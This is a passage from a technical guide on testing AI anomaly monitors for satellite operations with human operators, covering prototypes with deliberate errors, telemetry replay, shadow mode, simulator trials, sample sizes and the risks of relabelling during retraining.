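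The study was small and the researchers call its results preliminary, but they suggest a simple remedy. The team decides in advance how many errors of each kind to include, and software assigns them at random, so the hidden person only has to supply the right answer. A prototype that shows only alerts doesn't need a hidden person, since a list of times and parameters is enough.

### Why the prototype has to make mistakes

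Suppose a team compares two screens that propose a cause for each of 20 alerts. Engineers spend four minutes per alert on the first screen, which leads them through the plots, and one minute on the second, which shows the cause in large type. If every proposed cause is right, engineers make 20 correct decisions with either screen, and the second saves an hour. If four causes are wrong, engineers might catch three of them with the first screen and none with the second. A test with an AI that is always right would therefore favour the screen that leads engineers to check less.

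Prototype tests without deliberate errors may be common. Jansen and Colombo cite a review of Wizard of Oz studies with robots, in which only 3.7 per cent included such errors. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto point out in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* that people who evaluate such a system may not suspect it can be wrong. Engineers in a prototype test should know that the monitor makes mistakes, as they would in service, but not when it will make them.

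The monitor's own record is the best source of realistic mistakes. A team can run the monitor on past telemetry and compare its alerts with the anomaly reports. Another source is ViDA, the German centre's viewer, where engineers can reclassify false detections. Del Moro and colleagues intend to use these corrections, once validated, to improve the detector, and a designer could also replay the same cases in a prototype.

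Suppose two years of records contain 200 alerts, of which 20 were real, and six anomalies that produced no alert. A test session with 30 alerts would keep the same proportions:

| Type of case | Two years of records | One test session |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | 180 | 27 |
| Real alert, on time | 15 | 2 |
| Real alert, over a day late | 5 | 1 |
| Anomaly with no alert | 6 | 1 |

The team then picks real cases of each type. If a third of the false alerts came from manoeuvres, about nine of the 27 it picks should also come from manoeuvres, because engineers learn to recognise such patterns. A late alert should appear when it would really have arrived, which for ATHMoS is after the next daily run.

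The missed anomaly should come late in the session, because the people in Parasuraman's gauge experiment did worse only after some time with steady software. Each session should have only one miss, because people who notice several will start checking everything, as Dixon's students did with the miss-prone aid. One miss per session gives very little data, so it is better to test more people.

Even a careful script compresses almost four months of alerts into an afternoon. It can show how engineers handle a mix of good and bad alerts, but not how they behave after three quiet weeks.

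### Replaying recorded telemetry

A replay feeds old telemetry through the real monitor and interface as if it were arriving live. It takes more effort than a scripted list of alerts because the software has to work, but it exposes problems such as slow plots and gaps in the data.

*Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* describes a similar set-up in medicine. Nurses and doctors worked through simulated caseloads of heart-failure patients whose home measurements had triggered alerts. For each patient, they chose one of four responses, from no further action to sending a nurse, and the simulator recorded how long they took. The purpose was to compare how different alert algorithms affected workload and decisions. A satellite team could compare alert thresholds in the same way.

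ESA's public test data are better suited to testing a detector than to testing the engineers who will use it. *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) lists several difficulties that a detector would face in the data from one mission, including anomalies that are hard to spot and normal behaviour that changes over time. But the data are anonymous, so an engineer can't use what they know about a particular battery or heater. A team that wants to test its engineers needs telemetry from its own satellite.

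A recording also can't respond to commands. If the engineer switches off a heater, the temperature still follows the recording. Replay can therefore test whether people can detect and diagnose a fault, but testing whether they can fix it requires a simulator.

### The Air Force's simulator test

The AESOP team ran its final test in a simulator with twelve active-duty satellite operators, none of whom had helped with the design. All had at least 18 months' experience with the old interface and less than 90 minutes of training on the new one. Each operator flew the same three passes with both interfaces: a telemetry check, a pass with planned commands and a pass with an unexpected anomaly. Half used AESOP first.

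| Measure | Old interface | AESOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to open the correct procedure for the anomaly | 24.8 s | 8.4 s |
| Average workload over all passes (0–100) | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| Median workload in the anomaly pass (0–100) | 33.2 | 11.1 |
| Average usability score (0–100) | 56.0 | 83.5 |
| Failed passes out of 36 | 2 | 0 |

The differences in time, workload and usability were statistically significant, although workload in the simple telemetry check was about the same with both interfaces. The two failures happened in the anomaly pass. One operator never saw the anomaly, and the other saw it but never enabled commanding, so none of the corrective commands reached the satellite.

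These are good results for an interface the operators had only just learned. The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. The usual way to measure it is to freeze the simulation and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. The researchers had only three hours for six passes, so they measured the time taken to find the right procedure instead. That is a reasonable measure of how quickly operators notice and recognise a problem, but an operator can open the right checklist without knowing what the satellite will do next. The researchers also acknowledge that the scenarios were too easy. Each operator met the same anomaly twice, so they knew what to expect the second time. Alternating the order shares that advantage between the interfaces but doesn't remove it.

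The test compared two ways of showing operators what was wrong and did not examine how they responded to false alerts. A team that used the same measures to evaluate an AI monitor could mistake over-reliance for success, because an operator who accepts every alert without checking will also be fast and report a low workload.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on live telemetry while operators work without seeing its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that this tests software on the real mix of cases, which past data may not capture. A satellite team would learn how many alerts to expect each week and what happens when a ground station drops out. At the rates in the invented record, three months would bring about 22 false alerts but only about three anomalies. The team could roughly estimate the workload from this, but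 would have far too few anomalies to estimate how often the monitor misses one.

Shadow mode also does not show how people will respond. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital trial that hid the AI's findings from radiologists. This protected patients from automation bias, but the trial could not measure that bias as a result. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that an evaluation can show whether a tool will work in practice only if people have to respond to it.

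Few teams seem to fill this gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that teams running these trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures and paid relatively little attention to how people would use the software. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines exist for running such trials.

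One compromise is to show the output to somebody who isn't on duty. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a plan for air-traffic-control trials, specifies a passive shadow mode in which the new system runs without interfering with operations. A satellite team could have a spare engineer read the alerts and write down what they would do. The team could then count how many wrong alerts the engineer accepted. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats people's acceptances and overrides as evidence that a silent trial can't provide. The spare engineer may be less careful than usual, though, because the decisions have no consequences.

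Shadow mode usually comes last because it needs a working monitor and takes several months. If the detector already exists, it makes sense to start logging its output while the designers are still sketching, so that the other prototypes can use the detector's logged errors.

### ESA's AISHGO project

AISHGO (AI for Automation of Satellite Health Monitoring and Ground Operations) is a project by ESA, the German centre and several partners. According to Policella and colleagues, the project began with four use cases and built a minimum viable product for each, the smallest version that could test whether the idea was useful. It then merged the four products into two tools.

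| Use case | First version | Final tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating ground-station incidents | Assistant that searched and classified a couple of years of past incidents | AIIA |
| Predicting maintenance | Warnings about the atomic clocks at ground stations | AIIA |
| Detecting known anomalies in telemetry | Search for chosen combinations of events, commands and readings | SMAI |
| Forecasting long-term satellite health | Detection of changes in trends | SMAI |

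For the atomic clocks, the developers used recordings from two ground stations, made between 2019 and 2024, and compared the software's detections with the manufacturer's reports and old maintenance tickets. They had planned to learn normal behaviour from the data, but the clocks had been outside their specifications so often that the recordings contained too little of it. They combined forecasts, trend detection and limit checks instead. This version found several past problems about a week early on average, including one the clock team had not noticed at the time. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms this version raised.

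The plan was then to measure the clock tool's accuracy "in shadow mode until trust is achieved". Trust is a poor stopping rule, because people can come to trust a tool that has had no difficult cases. A safer rule would set a minimum number of real problems and a maximum share of false warnings.

The developers left email notifications and user accounts out of the first version of the telemetry search because they were confident those features would work. The AI features were still ideas. This was a sensible way to find out with little work whether engineers wanted such a search, but it couldn't show how engineers would respond to a notification or a wrong AI suggestion.

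Users did not want another application, so the developers planned early on to build SMAI into the existing viewers, NgWebMUST at ESA and ViDA at the German centre, and chose the same web technologies. AIIA, which includes the Engi assistant, remained separate because neither centre had a similar tool. Integration saves engineers from switching between programs but requires another round of testing. In ViDA, SMAI's results appear alongside ATHMoS's detections, and an engineer who sees nothing flagged by either tool may feel safer than their track records justify.

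The project listed 25 success measures across the four use cases. Most concern time saved, the number of users, ease of use, or whether the tool could serve other missions and systems. The accuracy of the clock predictions is the clearest check on whether the AI is right. The project also has a test bench that runs standard questions through Engi several times because its answers vary, but these tests don't involve users.

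None of the measures counts how often engineers accept a wrong answer or overlook a problem that the tool missed. Time saved and user numbers can both improve when engineers stop checking the tools' output. To measure over-reliance on AIIA, the project could give engineers past incidents with known causes, attach the wrong category to some of them, and compare their conclusions with those of engineers who saw no category. For SMAI, it could hide the match for a known fault and see which engineers still find it.

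### CERN's planned evaluation

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński et al., 2025) describes a plan to measure more of what operators do. It proposes a language-model assistant for the people who run the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. CERN's ALICE experiment can't record physics data without this detector. The assistant would suggest how to deal with faults, based on approved documents and past problems. The team would test it in a laboratory and then run a pilot in which it could give advice but not send commands. There are no results yet.

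During the pilot, the team would record how long operators take to diagnose each fault with and without the assistant, how many manual commands they issue per shift, how often they call experts and how quickly they acknowledge alarms. Questionnaires before and after the assistant is introduced would cover workload, time pressure and trust. Operators would also mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

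Having operators mark suggestions as correct or wrong is a weak check on over-reliance, since an operator who believes a wrong suggestion will probably mark it correct. An expert could review a sample once the real causes are known. The team hopes to see fewer manual commands, but the number would also fall if operators overlooked faults. Diagnosis times could also be misleading if operators use the assistant mainly for difficult problems. The plan doesn't mention deliberately wrong suggestions, which the team could safely add to the laboratory test.

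### A replay script for one fault

The failing thermostat on XMM-Newton would make a good replay because it drifted for two months before any limit alarm went off. At one 48-hour orbit per minute, replaying 80 days of telemetry would take 40 minutes. The team would rename the parameter, since some engineers may know the case.

Suppose eight engineers each look after 40 parameters while writing log entries as a second task. The script withholds the monitor's alert about the thermostat, and the other alerts come from the monitor's record.

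| Minute | Date in the recording | What the engineer sees | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24 April–12 May | Normal thermostat; a false alert at minute 3 and a real one about another unit at minute 7 | Time to open each alert, plots viewed, verdict |
| 10 | 14 May | Thermostat begins to open at a lower temperature; no alert | Whether and when the engineer opens its plot |
| 11–19 | 16 May–1 June | Drift continues; false alerts at minutes 13 and 17 | The same, plus log entries completed |
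| 20 | 3 June | Screen goes blank, with questions about five parameters, including the thermostat | What the engineer thinks is happening and expects next |
| 21–29 | 5–21 June | Drift continues; a late but real alert about another unit at minute 26 | Time to open the alert, plots viewed, verdict |
| 30 | 23 June | Scheduled check of the thermostat plot | Verdict, reason and time taken |
| 31–39 | 25 June–11 July | Temperature dips to almost 22 °C, still within limits | Any report of a fault |
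| 40 | 13 July | Limit alarm | Time to work out when the drift began |

A second group of eight does the same work without the AI monitor. Two more groups get the thermostat alert, one at minute 12 and the other at minute 25. Each person does only one version, because the fault wouldn't surprise them a second time.

The team should decide before the first session which results would require design changes. If six of the eight engineers without the monitor open the thermostat plot before the questions at minute 20, but only two of those with it do, the screen is probably leading people to assume that no alert means no problem. If more than two engineers in any group look at the plot at minute 30 and call it normal, the team should revise the plot, perhaps by drawing an older, healthy period behind the current data. If more than two engineers in the minute-12 group close the alert without looking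 at the longer history, the team should make that history harder to overlook in the alert panel.

Even if all eight engineers in a group find the drift, the true failure rate could be about 30 per cent. A replay this small can justify rejecting a design but not approving one.

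## Testing operators and monitor together

To approve a design, a team needs a larger trial than the thermostat replay, with operators using the monitor much as they would in service. The team often already knows how accurate the monitor is on past data and what operators think of it, but neither can replace the trial.

Testing a monitor on past data shows how many faults it flags, but not how operators respond to an alert or how much less they check the telemetry when there isn't one. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, makes this point about nuclear safety reviewers, using figures from medicine. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below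 baseline. Testing the models alone would have revealed the bias, but not how closely clinicians would follow the biased model's advice.

Operators' opinions can mislead too, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Stein cites simulator research in which pilots said beforehand that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but then did so in the simulator.

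### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the fuller tests of operators with AI support. Ninety-two volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 possible alarms. They were split into four equal groups. The first had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI support.

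*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI support combined two models. The first used the plant's physical equations to link faults, possible actions and their costs. It identified the fault, sometimes before any alarm, and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. The second model learned by trial and error to propose an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve. The screen showed that setting if it fell within the range the first model recommended, and otherwise showed the range.

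All participants faced the same three scenarios in the same order. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 87 of the participants. The table shows what changed when people had AI support as well as on-screen procedures.

| Scenario | Task | Difference with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the nitrogen flow by hand after a tank's automatic pressure control fails | Faster first action and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
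| 2 | Switch to a slow backup after the main nitrogen supply fails, and adjust a pump in the meantime | Faster and more accurate, with less serious consequences |
| 3 | Keep the reactor from overheating, amid a flood of alarms, while somebody repairs the cooling | Almost none, except that people acknowledged more alarms |

The researchers ran nearly 100 significance tests, about five of which would come out positive by chance, but the gains in speed are too clear to be due to chance. However, the researchers timed everyone from the moment the fault began, and the AI could name a fault before the first alarm, so it had a head start. An ordinary alarm with a tighter limit might have produced part of the gain.

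AI support made no significant difference to the error rate in any scenario. In the third, only colouring the alarms by priority reduced errors. That result is only just significant and could be due to chance, but it shows why a trial should include cheap improvements, so that their effects aren't attributed to the AI.

Abbas and colleagues compared workload and situation awareness between groups with and without AI support. People with AI support reported somewhat less workload, but the overall difference was not statistically significant and only frustration was clearly lower. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness rose, but their results and discussion show that it fell. The eye-tracking data are consistent with a fall, since people with AI support looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures after a critical alarm.

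The size of that fall is hard to judge because the two groups got different tests. In each scenario, a researcher asked three questions while the plant kept running and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People without AI support had to say which alarm to verify first and why, while people with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. The AI-supported group also got its first question as early as the second minute, instead of around the sixth. People in that group who accepted more of the AI's suggestions scored higher, which makes sense if the questions were partly about the suggestions. The experiment is weak evidence that situation awareness fell, but a good reason to check for a loss in the next trial.

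Participants' ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the designs because they did not reflect the improvement in performance. In the second scenario, people with AI support recovered much faster, but they rated the help they got from the procedures at 3.98 out of 5, while people with on-screen procedures alone rated it at 4.15. The question did not ask about the AI directly.

Observers also saw problems that don't show up in averages. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately and that some skipped steps in it. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the full procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to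 the reactor alarm, but none of them did. One person trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue.

The experiments did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's proposed settings as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error, so an operator who rightly ignored a bad suggestion would have scored badly. In effect, they compared having no AI with having an AI that is right. A satellite team needs to test two more conditions.

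### A trial with four conditions

Suppose a team wants to know whether its engineers will catch a battery heater that has begun to stay on too long. It could run these four conditions:

| Condition | What happens in the session | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The heater fails; engineers have limit checks and plots | How well people do alone |
| AI right | The same failure, and the monitor flags it | How much a correct alert helps |
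| AI silent | The same failure, with no alert from the monitor | How much people rely on silence |
| AI wrong | The heater is healthy, but the monitor flags it | How often people act on a false alert |

The fault has to be the same in the first three conditions. If the silent condition used a subtler fault, a low score there could simply mean that the fault was harder to see. A few engineers should also work through the healthy session without AI, since people sometimes report faults that aren't there even when no software has suggested one.

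The participants should be engineers who will use the monitor and had no part in designing it. The team assigns them to conditions at random, with a similar mix of experience in each, and tells them how often the monitor has been right and wrong. Those who get the monitor need time to get used to it. Parasuraman's participants took more than ten minutes to start neglecting their gauges. If the monitor flags something once a week, the engineers should ideally use it in their normal work for several weeks before the trial.

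Before the first session, the team also writes down what counts as catching the fault. For example, the engineer might have to name the heater and open an investigation before the temperature reaches its limit. A criterion like "looked concerned about the battery" is too vague, especially if the scorer knows which condition the engineer was in. Someone who doesn't know the condition should do the scoring.

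The false alert has to be one a sensible engineer might believe. A good choice is an old alert that the team took seriously and later closed as harmless. The team then records whether the engineer takes an action with a downside, such as switching to the backup heater. Opening a plot to check the alert is the right response and should not count as an error.

### Measures and their weaknesses

The main results are the share of operators who catch the fault and the share who report one when there is none. A team that leaves out the second figure will favour any design that makes people report everything.

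Speed matters when harm comes quickly, but the average time to find a fault can be misleading because it leaves out people who never find it. If ten engineers all find the fault in 20 minutes with one screen, and only the four quickest find it with another, in 10 minutes, the second screen has the better average even though six engineers missed the fault. Reporting how many people found the fault by each deadline avoids this problem.

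Software logs record what an operator opened before acting. In the Turin experiment, people with AI support opened fewer procedures in the first scenario than people without it, but about as many process displays. Such counts are hard to interpret because someone who opens ten displays may be careful or lost. A more useful measure is whether the operator opened the one plot that could have contradicted the alert. For the heater, that might be its current or the other battery's temperature. The log still can't show whether the operator understood the plot.

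The best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), uses the same freeze-and-question method as the thermostat replay. Researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record, so operators don't have to rate their own awareness. But a question about the battery temperature may prompt the operator to check it when the session restarts. The team can mix that question with others about healthy units, or ask it only after the fault has passed.

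Asking questions without stopping the simulator avoids the interruption but adds work. Some of the Turin participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or had many alarms. Amazu and colleagues still preferred this method to SAGAT, though their experiment did not include SAGAT. They also had participants rate their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario. The questionnaire is easy to run, but an operator who missed the fault has no way of knowing that their awareness was poor.

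The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. Many plant owners use it, but it has limitations, according to Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, which describes simulator research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). People answer after the task, their answers may be biased, and the index is based on the assumption that people have a single supply of attention, although seeing, listening and deciding may draw on different ones.

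A low workload score can also be a bad sign. In two experiments, Watkins and colleagues had novices follow emergency procedures with automation in a simulated reactor control room. When the task was to watch instruments for abnormal values, brain oxygen levels suggested hard mental work, while the brain's electrical activity suggested low alertness. The researchers think this pattern reflects the effort of staying watchful when little happens. People in that state may feel they have little to do and still be likely to miss something. Although the main task seemed easy, participants got only about 60 per cent right on a second task, which was to acknowledge changes in a gauge. A second task of this kind is probably a better measure of spare attention than a questionnaire, provided it resembles something operators really do.

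Trust ratings are the weakest of these measures. Participants in the reactor experiments relied on the automation for about 94 per cent of tasks that required confirming a known value but only about 47 per cent of those that required spotting an abnormal one, and a single trust score can't describe both. Abbas and colleagues compared several participants in detail. One who followed the written procedures instead of the AI, and failed, gave the AI a higher trust rating than another who had followed it, perhaps because they believed its advice would have worked. Trust ratings may help to explain what people did, but a team that wants to know whether operators rely on the monitor should look at whether they checked its output.

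### When the pair beats the operator

Suppose the trial gives these results. Operators without AI catch 80 per cent of faults. With AI, they catch 95 per cent of the faults it flags but only 55 per cent of those it misses, because they look less closely when it is silent. If m is the share of faults the monitor misses, the pair catches

0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.55 × m = 0.95 − 0.40 × m

This is more than 80 per cent only if m is below 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5 per cent. In general, the pair beats the unaided operator if

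m < (p_flagged − p_alone) / (p_flagged − p_silent)

where each p is the share of faults operators catch in that condition.

| Faults the monitor misses | Faults the monitor flags | Faults the pair catches | Faults operators catch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 93% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

The 37.5 per cent limit assumes that operators catch 55 per cent of the faults the monitor misses, which may not hold in service. Operators have little reason to check a monitor that rarely misses, so they may catch far fewer of the faults it does miss. If they caught only 20 per cent, the pair would do worse than operators alone once the monitor missed more than 20 per cent of faults.

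The average also doesn't show which faults operators handle worse with the monitor. They do worse on any fault the monitor can't detect, scoring 55 per cent with it and 80 per cent without it, however good the average is. If one of those faults could end the mission, the team should keep checking for it another way.

The formula leaves out the harm done by false alerts. At its strict setting, the invented monitor catches 80 per cent of anomalies and gives about seven false alerts a day. With one anomaly a day, operators and monitor together would catch 0.07 more anomalies a day than operators alone, or about one more every two weeks. If operators also take a needless action after 5 per cent of false alerts, they take 0.35 needless actions a day, or five for every extra anomaly caught. That would be well worth accepting if the action is drawing a plot, but might not be if it is switching to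 a backup heater.

The first row of the table shows a different problem. The monitor flags 95 per cent of faults, but the operator and monitor together catch only 93 per cent, because operators dismiss some correct alerts and don't catch enough of the monitor's misses to make up for it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed more promise. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people an explanation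 or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, and today's AI is much stronger. If the pattern holds, more pairs will resemble the first row of the table as AI gets stronger. For telemetry, though, comparing the pair with the AI alone is partly artificial, because a monitor can flag a battery but somebody still has to find out what is wrong with it. Tests should report separate figures for the operators, the monitor and the pair. If the pair does worse than the monitor, the team should find out which correct alerts the operators dismissed and why.

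### How many operators the trial needs

The silent condition works only once for each person, because a second silent fault would mostly measure the caution they learned from the first. Twenty engineers who each do three silent sessions therefore do not provide 60 independent results.

Small numbers can make a design look much safer than it is. If all n operators succeed, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, is

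1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Operators, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

If one operator fails, the team needs to test 93 operators in total to show a failure rate below 5 per cent. That result applies only to one fault presented in one way.

Comparing two conditions takes just as many people. A trial needs about 54 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80 to 55 per cent. If 11 of 20 operators in the silent group succeeded, the result would match the example's 55 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. Even if the other two figures were exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from 24 to 83 per cent, so the trial would do little to help the team decide whether the monitor is good enough.

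The Columbus control centre had 14 certified controllers for the job that Hartmann and colleagues studied. Most satellite teams are no larger, so they can't run this trial properly on their own, but they can partly compensate. Each engineer can take part in all four conditions, with a different fault each time, as long as the silent fault comes last. This gives four results per person instead of one, though practice and tiredness will affect the last session most. Several missions that use the same monitor could also pool their engineers. A team can also look only for large effects. If 12 of 14 engineers miss a silent fault that most of them would normally catch, the problem with the design is clear without a significance test.

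The number of participants matters for the secondary questions too. Watkins and colleagues had 31 in their second experiment, and estimated that this gave them only a 38 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation, such as one between trust and performance. A link may well exist even if a trial of that size doesn't find it.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

Nuclear regulation already has a test for people and equipment together, called integrated system validation. The NRC's staff use the guide NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012) to review the human-factors work behind a reactor's control room. Validation comes near the end of that work, after the designers have analysed the tasks, decided on staffing, and prepared the displays, procedures and training.

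Crews who represent the plant's future operators then work through scenarios on a simulator that closely reproduces the control room. The scenarios include normal operation, accidents, and failures of the displays and automation. The designers set pass-or-fail criteria in advance, such as keeping the reactor within safe limits. Other measures, such as workload, mostly help explain why a crew struggled. When a crew fails, the designers have to find the cause, correct it and test again. They also have to leave a margin, because performance may vary more in service than it did in the test.

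A satellite team could copy much of this at modest cost. It would test a whole shift, including the handover, the call to the on-call engineer and the written procedures, instead of one engineer at a screen. One scenario would freeze the monitor without warning, as happened to FirstEnergy's alarms. The team could then see whether anyone notices and whether operators can work with the limit checks alone.

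Validation of this kind is good at finding specific problems, but it can't show that failures are rare. If six crews all pass a scenario, the true failure rate could still be 39 per cent. Regulators accept this partly because they also rely on earlier analyses and the plant's automatic safety systems. A satellite team that uses the test without similar analyses and safety systems should expect less from it.

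The practice does not yet fully account for AI. Watkins and colleagues studied fairly conventional automation and list AI as a subject for future research. Their report is not official guidance, but they suggest that reviewers examine several measures of workload, check whether people can stay vigilant, and be wary of claims that one operator can watch several reactors. Stein adds that the existing rules cover systems that plant owners submit for approval, but not AI that the regulator's own staff might use to review those submissions, where over-reliance could do just as much harm.

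### What a simulator leaves out

Faults are far more common in simulator sessions than in routine operations. The invented two-year record has 26 anomalies, or about one every four weeks. A two-hour session with one fault has a fault rate more than 300 times as high, and the engineer expects something to go wrong because they know it is a test. The 55 per cent from the silent condition is therefore probably higher than it would be in routine operations.

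Trust also takes longer to develop than a trial lasts. Watkins and colleagues point out that a single session captures only people's first impressions of the automation. Their participants had only moderate trust in a highly reliable system, and the researchers suspect complacency would become more likely as people got used to it. Stein expects the same over months or years of reviewing documents.

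The stakes are different too, though it isn't clear whether this makes engineers perform better or worse. No satellite is at risk in a simulator, which may make them careless. But they know somebody is recording every click, and Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, both when automation gave wrong advice and when it gave none.

The team can narrow some of these gaps by running the trial during ordinary shifts, on a console that replays recorded telemetry alongside the engineer's other work. They can also spread the sessions over several months without announcing which one contains the fault, so engineers know a test is coming but not when. This takes much longer than a week in a simulator and still includes only one silent fault per person, so it makes sense to compare designs in the simulator and use the slower trial for the best one.

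## Running the system in service

A monitor and its satellite both keep changing after the monitor has passed its trial. The satellite ages, engineers correct the monitor's mistakes, and developers replace parts of its software. Within a year, the team may be using a version of the monitor that nobody has tested with operators.

### Relabelling at the German centre

When an ATHMoS detection turns out to be harmless, an engineer can reclassify it as normal in the viewer. According to Helmsauer and colleagues, someone then verifies the new label by hand, after which the software adds the relabelled data to its one-month model the following night and to its one-year model the next weekend.

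Retraining leaves out data that earlier runs gave high priority unless those data have been labelled "normal", so the label changes what the monitor treats as usual. The monitor stops flagging a behaviour only after enough similar cases have been relabelled. This gives some protection against a single labelling mistake, but engineers have to keep dismissing rare, harmless events. To address this, the developers were working in 2025 on an algorithm that suppresses new detections if they are very similar to earlier relabelled cases.

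Helmsauer and colleagues don't say how many cases are enough. The clustering step discards patterns that appear in less than one per cent of windows, which offers a rough guide if it treats relabelled data like any other data. A month contains 1,440 windows, so a pattern would need about 15 to be kept in the one-month model and about 175 in the one-year model. A label that covers one full day contains 48 windows, which could be enough for the one-month model but not for the one-year model. ATHMoS treats behaviour that is unusual for the year but ordinary for the month as a trend, without high priority. On this estimate, one wrong label in the afternoon could take a fault off the high-priority list by the next morning.

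### How a wrong label hides a growing fault

A simpler monitor shows how the damage builds up. Suppose it flags a bearing whenever the day's temperature is more than 1 °C above the highest value in its normal data, which is 20 °C. The bearing is wearing out and warms by 0.1 °C a day. The limit check is set at 30 °C.

The first alert comes on day 11, at 21.1 °C. An engineer sees a difference of about a degree, attributes it to the season and labels the reading normal. That label raises the highest normal value to 21.1 °C, so the next alert doesn't come until day 22, when the temperature is again about a degree above the highest normal value. If engineers keep accepting the same explanation, they will have closed nine alerts by day 99, none of which looked worse than the one before, because each label raised the baseline for the next. The bearing reaches its limit on day 100, 89 days after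 the first alert.

Retraining without labels could be worse. If this monitor added every day's reading to its normal data overnight, each new reading would be only 0.1 °C above the last and no alert would ever appear. ATHMoS reduces this risk by keeping a full year of data and excluding high-priority detections. However, a drift that it has classed as a trend is not high priority, so the retraining rule does not exclude it.

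The best safeguard for the bearing is a fixed reference period. If the plot always shows the first healthy month, the engineer sees differences of 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 °C at successive alerts, and by the third, seasonal change is a poor explanation. Leaving an alert unresolved also keeps its data out of training until engineers know the cause. A label for a planned event should apply only during that event. "Normal during a lunar calibration" is much safer than "normal", although even the narrower label can hide a fault, as the loose thermistor on Sentinel-3A shows.

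The second check helps only if it is independent. Two-person crews in the flight simulations over-relied on the aid as often as people working alone, and a colleague who reads "seasonal, normal" before looking at the plot will probably agree. It would be better to show the verifier the plot before the label. If engineers relabel 100 detections a year and get ten wrong, a verifier who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes leaves two in the training data, while one who catches 20 per cent leaves eight.

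Engineers also need a way to correct the monitor when it labels an anomaly as normal. Helmsauer and colleagues plan to let them mark such a stretch of data as an anomaly, which would exclude it from later training. When a team discovers a wrong label, it should remove the mislabelled data, retrain the monitor and rerun it over the whole period since the mistake. Otherwise the bad data could stay in the one-year model for up to a year, and any other faults the monitor missed because of it would remain undetected.

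Updating a model also risks losing what it learned from older data. De Canio and colleagues used monthly batches of ESA's public data to compare three ways of updating a telemetry forecasting model. They trained each version on the first three weeks of a month and tested it on the last week.

| Data used for each update | Forecast error, 5 channels | Forecast error, 42 channels | Forecast error, 56 channels |
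|---|---|---|---|
| All history and the current month | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Current month only | 0.39 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Current month and a small sample of history | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Keeping no history made the forecast error three to four times as large. Keeping a random 10 per cent sample of past data recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and used about 72 per cent less memory than keeping everything. This is a good reason to keep some history, but the study did not measure fault detection, and a model that has learned a fault will forecast that fault very well.

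### Testing an update before operators depend on it

Relabelling changes the monitor's data, but developers also change its methods. The German team, for example, replaced the smoothing step. Such a change can affect every parameter at once.

The team tests changes on stored data first. Its pipeline lets users choose settings, upload real or artificial telemetry, and get an automatic report comparing the results. Artificial faults are useful because the developers know exactly where they put them. When they gave counters their own category, they inserted sudden jumps and changes of slope and checked that the new method found them. Such tests can show that an update still finds the faults somebody thought of. A team should also keep some recorded faults out of tuning, since developers can easily adjust the software until it passes a familiar test.

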